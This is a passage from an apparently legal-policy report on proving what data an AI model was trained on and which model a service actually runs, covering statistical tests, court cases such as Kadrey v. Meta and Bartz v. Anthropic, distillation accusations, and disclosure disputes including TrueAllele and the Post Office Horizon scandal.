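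These results all come from one small model. Repetition makes detection easier, and the test detected most papers once the model had trained on them between four and eight times. Texts used in fine-tuning also seem easier to detect. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 on six datasets, also using a comparison model. But in one dataset, the method detected only 19.8 per cent of the training texts at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

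A publisher that plans ahead can limit the risk of a false positive. It writes 1,000 nonsense sentences, picks one at random and hides it on many of its pages. Later it measures how well the model predicts each of the 1,000. If the developer never used the pages, the hidden sentence has a one in 1,000 chance of being the one the model predicts best. This method cannot show whether the developer used articles it collected before the sentence was added, and a developer that removes repeated text may delete the sentence.

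### Text that comes back out

Sometimes a model reproduces a long passage word for word, which is much better evidence that it was trained on the passage than a familiarity score. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 continuing its articles almost verbatim. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had fed the model parts of the articles. That objection may matter for damages, but it doesn't explain how the model could reproduce the rest of the text.

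A court in Munich relied on this kind of evidence in November 2025, in a case that the German music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over nine song lyrics. The judges compared the lyrics with the chatbot's answers to simple prompts. They found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, and concluded that the models contained the lyrics. When the court announced its judgment, OpenAI could still appeal.

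When a model reproduces a text, its source can still be unclear. A famous lyric appears on hundreds of websites, so its presence in a model doesn't show which copy the developer took, or whether the developer bypassed access controls to get it. A chatbot that searches the web may also be quoting a page it has just opened, so an expert would need to switch off the search function before testing it.

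Failing to extract a text from a model is very weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over Meta's Llama models, and experts used prompts designed to make the models recite the authors' books. They never got more than 50 words from any book, yet Meta's own records showed that it had trained on the books.

### Searching OpenAI's data

Lawyers have learned most from the files themselves. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) lists the *Times* and *Kadrey* cases among those in which developers resisted disclosure, arguing that it was too burdensome or threatened proprietary information. The plaintiffs in both cases still obtained a substantial amount of material.

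OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let book authors in a parallel suit inspect its training data in a secure room at its San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. Visitors could take notes but couldn't copy the data. OpenAI also set up two virtual machines for the *Times* and the *Daily News*, where the newspapers' experts could run their own search programs.

The newspapers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching by 14 November 2024, when OpenAI engineers erased the programs and search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. The newspapers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested, and said the affected drive was meant only for temporary storage.

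File names matter because a developer keeps many datasets and doesn't use all of them for every model. A search that finds an article shows that OpenAI held a copy, but the newspapers also needed to know which dataset the copy was in to connect the article to a particular model. An inspector can guard against a similar loss by recording the location of each hit as it appears and storing the record where the developer can't reach it.

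The dispute over chat logs concerned what ChatGPT told its users rather than what it was trained on. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would normally have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI no longer had to keep new logs under the order after late September. In November Wang ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant chats. Wang refused, partly because chats that copy nothing may also be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. Ordinary users' chats are useful evidence because neither side wrote the prompts for the lawsuit.

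The authors suing OpenAI also wanted two datasets that no longer existed. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed "Books1" and "Books2", with 12 billion and 55 billion tokens, but didn't explain where the books came from. The plaintiffs believe they came from Library Genesis, a large pirate library. OpenAI deleted both datasets in 2022, before the lawsuits. It first said it had deleted them because of "non-use" and later argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce internal messages about the deletion, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

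A court can still admit evidence of what a lost dataset contained, whatever penalty it might impose for the deletion. Rule 1004 allows other proof when the originals are gone, unless the party offering it destroyed them in bad faith. The authors could use invoices, download logs or an engineer's memory. OpenAI could use the same kinds of proof to show that a book was absent, but it would first have to satisfy the judge that it had not deleted the files in bad faith.

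### What Meta and Anthropic had written down

In *Kadrey*, the most damaging evidence about data came from ordinary office messages. Filings that became public in January 2025 showed Meta employees describing LibGen as a dataset they knew to be pirated. One engineer said that downloading it from a corporate laptop didn't feel right. According to a memo, the team had approval to use it after "escalation to MZ", apparently Mark Zuckerberg. With records like these, the plaintiffs did not need a statistical test.

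The authors still lost their main argument in June 2025, when Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training on their books was fair use on the record before him, largely because they had offered too little evidence of harm to the market. The ruling left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them. The authors have since asked Chhabria for permission to appeal the fair use ruling, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

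*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how precise such records can be. According to Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling, Anthropic downloaded 196,640 books from a collection called Books3 in early 2021, at least five million from LibGen in June 2021, and at least two million from another pirate library in July 2022. It later bought and scanned millions of printed books. Alsup held that training on the books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and a judge preliminarily approved the settlement.

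Alsup also found that Anthropic had kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. Possession is therefore weaker evidence of training than it looks, though a developer that holds a pirated book and denies training on it should still explain why it has the book. The settlement requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files once it no longer has to preserve them as evidence. Unless someone records the files' hashes first, a later plaintiff won't be able to check what was in them.

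### "We did not train on X"

The successful proof in these cases all showed that a developer had used or held something. Suppose the developer in the publisher's lawsuit wants to prove instead that it never trained on the publisher's later articles. It could offer an honest witness, a search of the model that found nothing, and a summary that omits the publisher, but the claim could still be false.

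The developer needs a complete record of the data, committed before the run began, and random replays to show that the run followed it.

An outsider can search the record for the articles. Banaei and colleagues did this because documents that were supposed to be new to the model in their experiment might already have been in its training data. They searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the published data for any overlap of at least 40 consecutive words. The search found matches for 156 documents they had chosen as unseen, which they then had to exclude. This shows that a search on this scale is feasible and that people's beliefs about what is in a dataset are unreliable. Banaei and colleagues acknowledge that the search could have missed shorter quotations and heavy paraphrases. It would also miss translations.

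The outsider would also have to search the training data of any model that generated synthetic text for the run. The EU template requires a provider to give some information about such a model even if the provider never released it, partly to prevent circumvention, but a general description isn't enough to search for one publisher's articles.

Compute offers a way to look for training that the record omits. Suppose the model has 100 billion parameters and the declared data comes to 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the run should have taken

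$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 1.5 \times 10^{13} = 9.0 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If trustworthy meters on the chips recorded $9.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the unexplained $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would be enough to train on another 500 billion tokens. Ten billion tokens of books would need only $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or 0.07 per cent of the run. Nobody measures compute that precisely, and the Commission tolerates errors of 30 per cent, so this check can rule out a second large dataset but not an addition as small as the books.

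Checking compute records also can't detect a data swap. Banaei and colleagues replaced official data with the same number of tokens of their own, so their run processed exactly as much text as the institute's. If a developer did this secretly, its compute record would still match its claims. Only replaying an altered segment, or a very sensitive test of the model, would expose the swap.

The developer therefore can't prove the claim outright, but it can limit the ways the claim could be false. Its expert could testify that no 40-word passage from the articles appears in the committed data, that 300 random segments replayed exactly, and that the meter readings allow for at most a stated number of extra tokens. The publisher could challenge each of these figures, which it couldn't do with a bare statement on a website.

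The argument still depends on a record that the developer made. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public data trust that would collect text from the internet, license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and check the claims of developers who said they used only its data. The trust would hold its own copy of what it had supplied, so a developer couldn't change the list unnoticed. It would still have to find out whether the developer had added other data, and Chan and colleagues concede that setting up a trust with enough power would take a lot of political will.

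## How can anyone tell which model is being served?

A developer's proof about its training data applies to one particular model, so it helps customers only if that model answers their requests. A customer sends text to a named service and gets text back, with nothing to show which model wrote it. Large models are expensive to run, so a company that sells access has a reason to switch to a smaller model, or to a copy of the same model with rounded weights, without changing the service's name.

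People who ask whether a service runs "the right model" may mean any of three things.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the same model weights? | Matching hashes | Both files, or a signed report from the server naming the file it loaded |
| Does the service behave like the declared model? | A statistical comparison of answers | The ability to send requests, and a trusted copy or service to compare with |
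| Was this model derived from another? | Traces of one training run in the other model | Both sets of model weights, or one developer's training order and the other model's predictions |

Comparing two models' hashes can give a different answer from comparing their behaviour. A copy with rounded weights has a different hash from the original but may behave almost identically. If a company adds a hidden instruction to every request, the hash stays the same but the behaviour changes.

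Behavioural tests resemble authentication by distinctive characteristics under Rule 901(b)(4), and both are weak when the characteristics could easily have come from another source. A response identifying the model as GPT-5 is about as weak a piece of evidence as the profile page in *Vayner*, since anyone could have written either. Tests are more useful when they check for characteristics that a different model would be unlikely to share.

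### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models generate words partly at random, and two identical copies will answer the same prompt differently, so a checker has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test, a standard way to check whether two sets of observations come from the same source. The checker collects one set of answers from the service and another from a trusted copy of the declared model, using the same prompts and settings. The checker then tries to disprove the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution.

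To measure the difference, the checker takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sets is

$$D = \bar{k}_{RR} + \bar{k}_{SS} - 2\,\bar{k}_{RS}$$

where $\bar{k}_{RR}$ is the average count for two answers from the reference copy, $\bar{k}_{SS}$ for two answers from the service, and $\bar{k}_{RS}$ for one of each. If the models are the same, the three averages are about equal and $D$ is close to zero. Suppose reference answers agree with each other at 9 positions on average, the service's answers at 8, and mixed pairs at only 6. Then $D = 9 + 8 - 12 = 5$.

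To judge whether a $D$ of 5 is large, the checker can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate $D$ for each split. If the real value exceeds 95 per cent of the recalculated ones, the checker rejects the null hypothesis, so an honest service has a 5 per cent chance of failing.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test caught rounded or watermarked versions of five models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider plants in the choice of words to recognise the text later.) The test caught every swap between unrelated models, but it told Llama 3 8B from Llama 3.1 8B in only 76 per cent of trials.

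In the summer of 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that offered one of four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the model weights Meta had released. Chance would explain one or two such results if all 31 services used Meta's weights, but not eleven. Some services' answers differed more from those of Meta's model than a different model's answers would have. The test can't show why a service's answers differed, and the cause might be rounding, a watermark or a mistake in the settings.

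### Cheaper tests

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The checker generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the genuine model, then ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable the words are to that model. If the service runs the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the service's answers should land in the top tenth, and if thirty do, the service is probably running something else. The prompts come from ordinary conversations, so a provider would find the audit hard to recognise. But the checker needs the genuine model's weights, so the test works only for models whose developers have released them.

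The two methods disagreed about a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service. The two-sample test flagged the service in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19 per cent. The service was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the two-sample test flagged the service in only 21 per cent of trials. An expert witness who reported the first result to a jury without looking for its cause would have accused an honest provider.

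*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) showed that one-word answers can identify a model, because language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, which cost $34.44 in total. The checker compares the service's answers with those of a trusted service, such as the developer's own, so the method also works for models whose weights are secret.

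Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, reduced the list in October to five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times. The checker compares the replies with 1,000 stored replies per question from a trusted service. One audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

| Test | Requests per audit | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample (2024) | 250 | 77% for rounded or watermarked copies (median) | 5%, by design |
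| Rank-based (2025) | 100 | 39–64% for 4-bit copies, 5–13% for 8-bit copies | 6–9% for the same model on another chip |
| One-word, full list (2026) | About 600 | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| One-word, short list (2026) | About 120 | 89.4% | 10.6% |
| Multiple-choice (2026) | 250 | Over 99.5% of decisions correct, for four declared models | 5%, by design, if the settings match |

These figures come from tasks of different difficulty. The rank-based figures are averages over providers that substitute anywhere from none to all of their answers, while the multiple-choice figure is for providers that substitute every answer. The rank-based test couldn't detect most of the 8-bit copies, which it flagged about as often as it flagged the genuine model.

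The 99.5 per cent figure is also a poor measure of how often the test raises false alarms. For each declared model, Miao and colleagues tried 16 models behind the service, and only one was the declared model itself. The test could have wrongly flagged that one 8 per cent of the time and still been right in 99.5 per cent of cases overall.

As in the tests of individual articles, false alarms can outnumber correct ones if most providers are honest. Suppose a regulator runs the full one-word test on 1,000 services, 50 of which are cheating. It will catch about 46 of the cheats and wrongly flag about 69 honest services, so 60 per cent of its accusations will be false.

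An honest service can also fail the test because its settings have changed. Miao and colleagues kept the same model but added an instruction, such as to answer in lower case or in a particular data format. For one DeepSeek model, the test then raised a false alarm in at least 99 per cent of audits. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it did so in at most 31 per cent of audits after minor changes. Different companies can also run the same model in noticeably different ways. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services, each offering the same model through two different providers. In ten pairs, the two services differed more from each other than the closest 5 per cent of pairs of different models did. Bruckner lists innocent explanations, including updated weights and openly permitted rounding.

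Providers can also imitate a fingerprint if they know which patterns a test measures.

### Unofficial resellers

Some developers don't sell access to their models in China, Russia and certain other countries, but unofficial resellers do, often at a discount. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested eight models on each of three popular services.

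Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83 per cent) failed a fingerprint test, which compares a service's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Another three matched the right model, but less closely than they should have. Two resellers' "GPT-5" answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Two resellers' Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every mismatch looked like a cheap substitute. In a trial with models the researchers controlled, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest services and missed 5 per cent of substitutes. The two-sample test wrongly flagged 4.67 per cent and missed 18.67 per cent.

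The 46 per cent failure rate applies only to the three services tested, and Zhang and colleagues don't extend it to the other 14. They say a fingerprint match supports, but doesn't prove, the claim that a model was substituted.

Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why identity and behaviour need separate tests. The versions at all three resellers matched the model's fingerprint, but they answered only about 37 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82 per cent through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. The resellers' versions also seemed safer, scoring about 0.67 for harmfulness under one attack meant to elicit harmful answers, compared with 0.90 for Google's service. A safety researcher who tested the model through a reseller would have got a reassuring result that didn't hold for Google's customers.

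### Was this model built from that one?

Fine-tuning is supposed to change a model's behaviour, so a difference in behaviour doesn't show that two models are unrelated. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares the models' weights instead. Its null hypothesis is that the two models began training from independent random values.

Each layer of a model contains thousands of small calculating units, and their order is arbitrary. If someone rearranged the units and adjusted the connections to match, the model would give the same answers. Similar units in two models that started independently would therefore be in the same positions only by chance, while a fine-tuned model keeps the order of the model it was made from. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how closely their positions match.

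Suppose a layer had only five units, and the test paired each unit in one model with the unit in the same position in the other. Five units can be ordered in 120 ways, so independent models would produce this result one time in 120. The p-value, meaning the chance of a match at least this close if the null hypothesis is true, is therefore about 0.8 per cent. Real layers have thousands of units, so the p-value for a derived model can be extremely small. The calculation doesn't depend on what data either developer used.

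Zhu and colleagues tried the test on every pair among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, and it found all 69 related pairs. The developers of one related model had copied Llama 2 and trained the copy on another 750 billion tokens. The test gives an exact p-value, but it needs both models' weights and a shared architecture, and it fails if someone has deliberately reordered the units. A second version lines the units up first, so it handles reordering and different architectures, but its p-value is only approximate. The researchers used this version to work out which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

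A company that offers its model only as a service won't hand over the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test such a model's origin without them, using the order of the training data. The method relies on the fading memory of training text that Choi and colleagues measured, which leaves traces even in a fine-tuned copy. The original developer takes examples from across its training run and measures how well the suspect model predicts each one. If the model tends to predict later examples better than earlier ones, it probably came from that run. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the run, in which case it could show this trend only by chance, provided the developer shuffled its data at random.

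In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the method gave a p-value of at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The developer needs its own training data in the original order, and either the probabilities that the suspect model gives to each token or enough of that model's answers to estimate them. The method can also work from text alone, using several hundred thousand tokens of the suspect model's writing, or only a few hundred if the developer repeats the last part of its training run with the data in different orders.

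This evidence would be much stronger if the claimant had lodged a commitment to the batch order before the run. Without one, a dishonest claimant could look at the suspect model first and then invent an order that fits.

The evidence is weaker if the checker has only the suspect model's answers and no training records. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave a suspect model and its supposed parent random snippets of text and counted how often both chose the same next token. They then compared this rate with the suspect's rate of agreement with several unrelated models. If the suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 38 per cent of the snippets, and with the most similar unrelated model on 24 per cent, it was probably derived from that parent. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, the test was correct in 90 to 95 per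 cent of the cases where it identified a parent, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. Nikolić and colleagues did not test it against anyone trying to hide a model's origin.

Other results suggest caution. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. In Bruckner's measurements, an Nvidia Nemotron model openly based on Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

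### Disputes over a model's origin

The simplest disputes end in an admission. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu-70B. Mistral's chief executive soon said that a customer's employee had leaked it, and that it was an early model Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later confirmed from the weights that Miqu derives from Llama 2 70B.

A few months later, a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that reads images, as their own work. Developers in China recognised it as their MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 with small changes. The code matched apart from details such as variable names. Llama 3-V could also read ancient characters from bamboo slips, which the Chinese team had scanned and labelled but never published, and it made the same mistakes as their model. Two members of the Llama 3-V team apologised and withdrew the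 model. The case is a strong example of authentication by distinctive characteristics, because outsiders could have acquired that ability only from the Chinese team's work.

Huawei's case was harder to judge. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused the company of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, after finding a strong correlation between statistical summaries of the two models' weights. Huawei denied basing Pangu on another company's model. The correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models match equally well, and the exact test for independence doesn't apply because the two architectures differ.

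Bruckner's survey raised a similar question about Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. Palmyra X5's one-word answers were as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation of fraud, and didn't notify companies before publishing, so the paper includes no reply from Writer. The result justifies asking Writer about the model's origin. Comparing the two models' weights would provide much better evidence, but Writer would have to allow it.

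### The distillation accusations

A developer can also build on a rival's model without copying its weights, by training on the model's answers. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), by April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale.

In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made the accusation officially in a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly used resellers to get around regional restrictions and hide who was making the requests.

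China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and without legal basis, according to *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Much of the ministry's reply defended distillation, describing it as a common and neutral technique and saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

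The agencies' passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot AI list the American models, the periods and the skills the companies supposedly copied. They contain no request logs, account records or test results that an outsider could check. The agencies also write that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025, months after the first versions of both R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions, and a wrong date doesn't make the whole accusation false, but a defence lawyer would challenge the date first.

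Distillation is hard to prove from the finished model. The independence test wouldn't find it, because Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random values, even when one learned from the other's answers. Similar behaviour is ambiguous, because a model could also have picked it up from the public web, which is full of text that American models wrote. An American developer's logs could show that certain accounts asked millions of suspicious questions. Investigators would still have to connect the accounts to a company, and then show that the company trained on the answers. The Anthropic book case showed that a company can hold material without training on it.

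The agencies recommend that American developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful. Developers could adapt this to produce evidence. As with the publisher's hidden nonsense sentence, a developer would choose some harmless oddities at random, commit to the list, and put them only in answers to suspect accounts. If a new Chinese model later showed the listed oddities but not the ones left off, the developer would have a result with a known false-alarm rate.

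### The model tested and the model released

Regulators and evaluators who test a model before its release need to know whether the developer then deploys the same one.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had come second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on anonymous answers. The version on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released. Meta had mentioned this in its announcement, but many readers missed it. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer. It also changed its own rules and added the released version, which ranked about 32nd. Outsiders could confirm the difference because Meta had published the model weights. With a closed model, they would have had only the service's answers as evidence.

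An evaluator could prepare for this by storing the tested model's replies to a few hundred simple questions and putting the same questions to the public service after release. The test would cost a few cents, but at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, running it every day would produce about 18 false alarms a year for an honest developer, and more whenever the developer changed its standard instructions. A failed test is therefore better used as a reason to request records than as a finding of deception. The test might also miss a small change that affects safety. Gao and colleagues detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, which still leaves a good chance of a miss.

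Some services show a short summary of the model's reasoning beside each answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes how an auditor can mark these summaries in advance. The auditor gives each approved model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use those words slightly more often. If an ordinary 200-word summary contains about 50 words from the list, give or take six, then one with 70 is good evidence that the approved add-on wrote it.

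However, the signal is in the summary, so a provider could have the approved model write the summary while a cheaper one writes the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that linking the summary to the answer would take further measures, such as attestation by the provider's servers. They also define a model's identity by its family and size, so a version with weaker safety training would count as the same model.

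To link the served model to the evaluated one, the evaluator would first hash the exact files it tested and record the standard instructions, sampling settings, and any filters or tools around the model. After release, each server would produce a signed report containing the hash of the model file it had loaded, and the evaluator would compare that hash with its own. If the developer rounded the model's weights before release, it would also need a signed record of that step, and the evaluator would have to decide whether to repeat its tests on the rounded version.

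Even then, a developer could keep a few servers running the tested model for inspection and send most customers to other servers. To prevent this, each server would also have to sign its answers with a key named in its report. An evaluator could then open an ordinary customer account, ask a question, and check whether the answer came from a server that had loaded the tested file.

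## What happens when the developer controls the proof?

Suppose a server that never loaded the tested file answers an evaluator's question. The cause might be a routine upgrade or a cheaper substitute. The deployment records would show which, but the developer holds them and can decline to share them. Cen and colleagues call this situation the "privatization of proof". A private party controls the evidence and can demand that anyone who asks for it justify the request, even though a good justification would need information that the same party holds.

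### A request that needs its own answer

In the dispute over articles used after 30 June, the publisher wants the records of every job that ran on the developer's chips in July. The developer objects that nobody has shown any sign of a July run. Such a sign would probably appear only in the job records, so if the judge accepts the objection, the publisher never finds out whether there was a run.

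Cen and colleagues found this circle repeatedly in cases about automated systems, mostly during discovery, the stage before trial when each side gets evidence from the other. US federal judges order a party to produce material only if it is relevant and the burden is proportionate to the case. A company can therefore argue that the other side doesn't need the material, or that producing it would cost too much or expose secrets.

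Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday. He applied for more than a hundred jobs through its screening tools and alleges that they discriminated by race, age and disability. He got past the first obstacle partly by luck, because one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which helped persuade the judge that a machine might have made the decision. Mobley then asked for the data Workday had used to check its tool for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed, although its own fact sheet described statistical tests for bias. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted this answer without further inquiry. When Mobley asked for other applicants' records, Workday said they belonged to the employers, and the employers sent him back to Workday, whose servers held the records.

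Cen and colleagues list seven things that a developer has and its challenger usually lacks:

- the model;
- the data;
- internal documentation;
- logs of how people use the system;
- expertise;
- compute;
- infrastructure, such as the software tools for working with large models.

Debates about access mostly concern the first four, but the last three matter just as much for claims about training. Replaying 1 per cent of a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $1 million. Even a publisher that had won access to every file it asked for might be unable to check them.

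One kind of access can often replace another, however. A developer that won't release its source code might let an expert test the program under supervision. Cen and colleagues build this idea into a three-part test for judges:

1. The judge asks whether the challenger is unable to prove its claim with the access it has, but could prove it with the developer's access. If not, the request fails.
2. The judge compares the requested access with the minimum needed to reproduce the elements of the legal claim.
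3. The developer may offer a substitute, if it serves the same purpose and is no worse in the balance of benefit and risk.

The comparison in the second step is

$$\frac{B_{\text{requested}}}{R_{\text{requested}}} \ge \frac{B_{\text{minimum}}}{R_{\text{minimum}}}$$

$B$ is the benefit, which Cen and colleagues measure by what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access on its own. $R$ is the developer's risk, the possible loss multiplied by its likelihood.

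Suppose, using invented figures, that the minimum is permission to ask the model questions, with a benefit of $200,000 and a risk of $20,000, a ratio of 10. A supervised search of the training data has a benefit of $3 million and a risk of $150,000. Its ratio is 20, so the judge allows it. A copy of the model weights has a benefit of $100 million, which is what it would cost to reproduce them, but there is a 5 per cent chance of a leak that costs the developer $1 billion. That makes the risk $50 million and the ratio only 2, so the judge refuses.

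The developer supplies most of the evidence about risk, which weakens the test. If the developer persuades the judge that the search carries a risk of $400,000, the ratio falls to 7.5 and the search fails too. The first step also requires a judge to guess what the challenger could prove with records that no outsider has seen. The third step seems the most useful, because a developer that objects to one kind of access has a reason to propose another. It may even accept an adverse inference, which lets the judge or jury assume that the hidden evidence would have hurt its case.

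### The TrueAllele source code

Criminal courts have faced this problem for years with TrueAllele, a program from the company Cybergenetics. Some DNA samples contain tiny amounts of DNA from several people and are too mixed for ordinary analysis. TrueAllele estimates how much more probable such a sample is if the suspect contributed to it than if an unrelated person did. Cen and colleagues identified 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed whether the program's source code should be disclosed. The courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them, and the standard they applied for scientific evidence made little difference.

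In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* in 2015, a California appeals court refused to order disclosure of the program's code. The defence expert had shown that she understood the program's method, which patents and articles described, and the court thought this weakened her claim to need the code. It also relied on published validation studies. Much of that evidence came from Mark Perlin, who had developed the program, had a financial interest in it and testified for the prosecution.

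New Jersey's appeals court took the opposite view in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Police had arrested Pickett after a fatal shooting in Jersey City and found a revolver along the route he had run. The DNA on the revolver was unsuitable for traditional analysis, but TrueAllele identified him as a source. The court held that the defence could have the program's source code and documentation, including bug reports and change logs, under a confidentiality order. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies, and the court didn't think he could settle whether his own program was reliable.

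A defendant in New Jersey must still show a "particularized need" for the code. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how the court can protect the company's secrets; and any other relevant facts.

Pickett could meet this requirement because others had already examined similar software. A federal judge had released the code of FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner had used in thousands of prosecutions. Reviewers found an undocumented step that left out some of the less informative DNA locations and could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey court also cited errors in the code of STRmix, a rival product. STRmix (2021) replied that some briefs in the case had misdescribed its software. All three courts that ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code had heard arguments based on reviews of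 comparable programs.

The first successful request therefore made later ones easier. The same may happen with claims about training runs. If an investigator documents one false compute total or one hidden dataset, the next challenger can cite it, and a judge will find it harder to dismiss the suspicion as speculation.

### The Post Office and Horizon

English law shows what can happen when a court presumes that a computer works. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer and that it had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the output. Baroness Chakrabarti summarised the old rule in a February House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

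The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, wanted the rule repealed because cases might fail on technical requirements, according to the Law Gazette. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). It adds that if the defence can show a possible malfunction, the party relying on the evidence must prove that the software worked.

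Sub-postmasters, who run local post offices, used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often treated it as missing money. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon data. To rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly, sub-postmasters needed evidence of faults in Horizon, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

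Disclosure in a civil case eventually revealed much of it. In *Bates v Post Office*, 555 claimants obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors and thousands of its engineers' fault reports. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter those accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, citing failures to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. By October 2025, officials had identified 611 people with convictions quashed under that Act, according to Davies-Jones (2026), *Letter from the Minister for Victims*.

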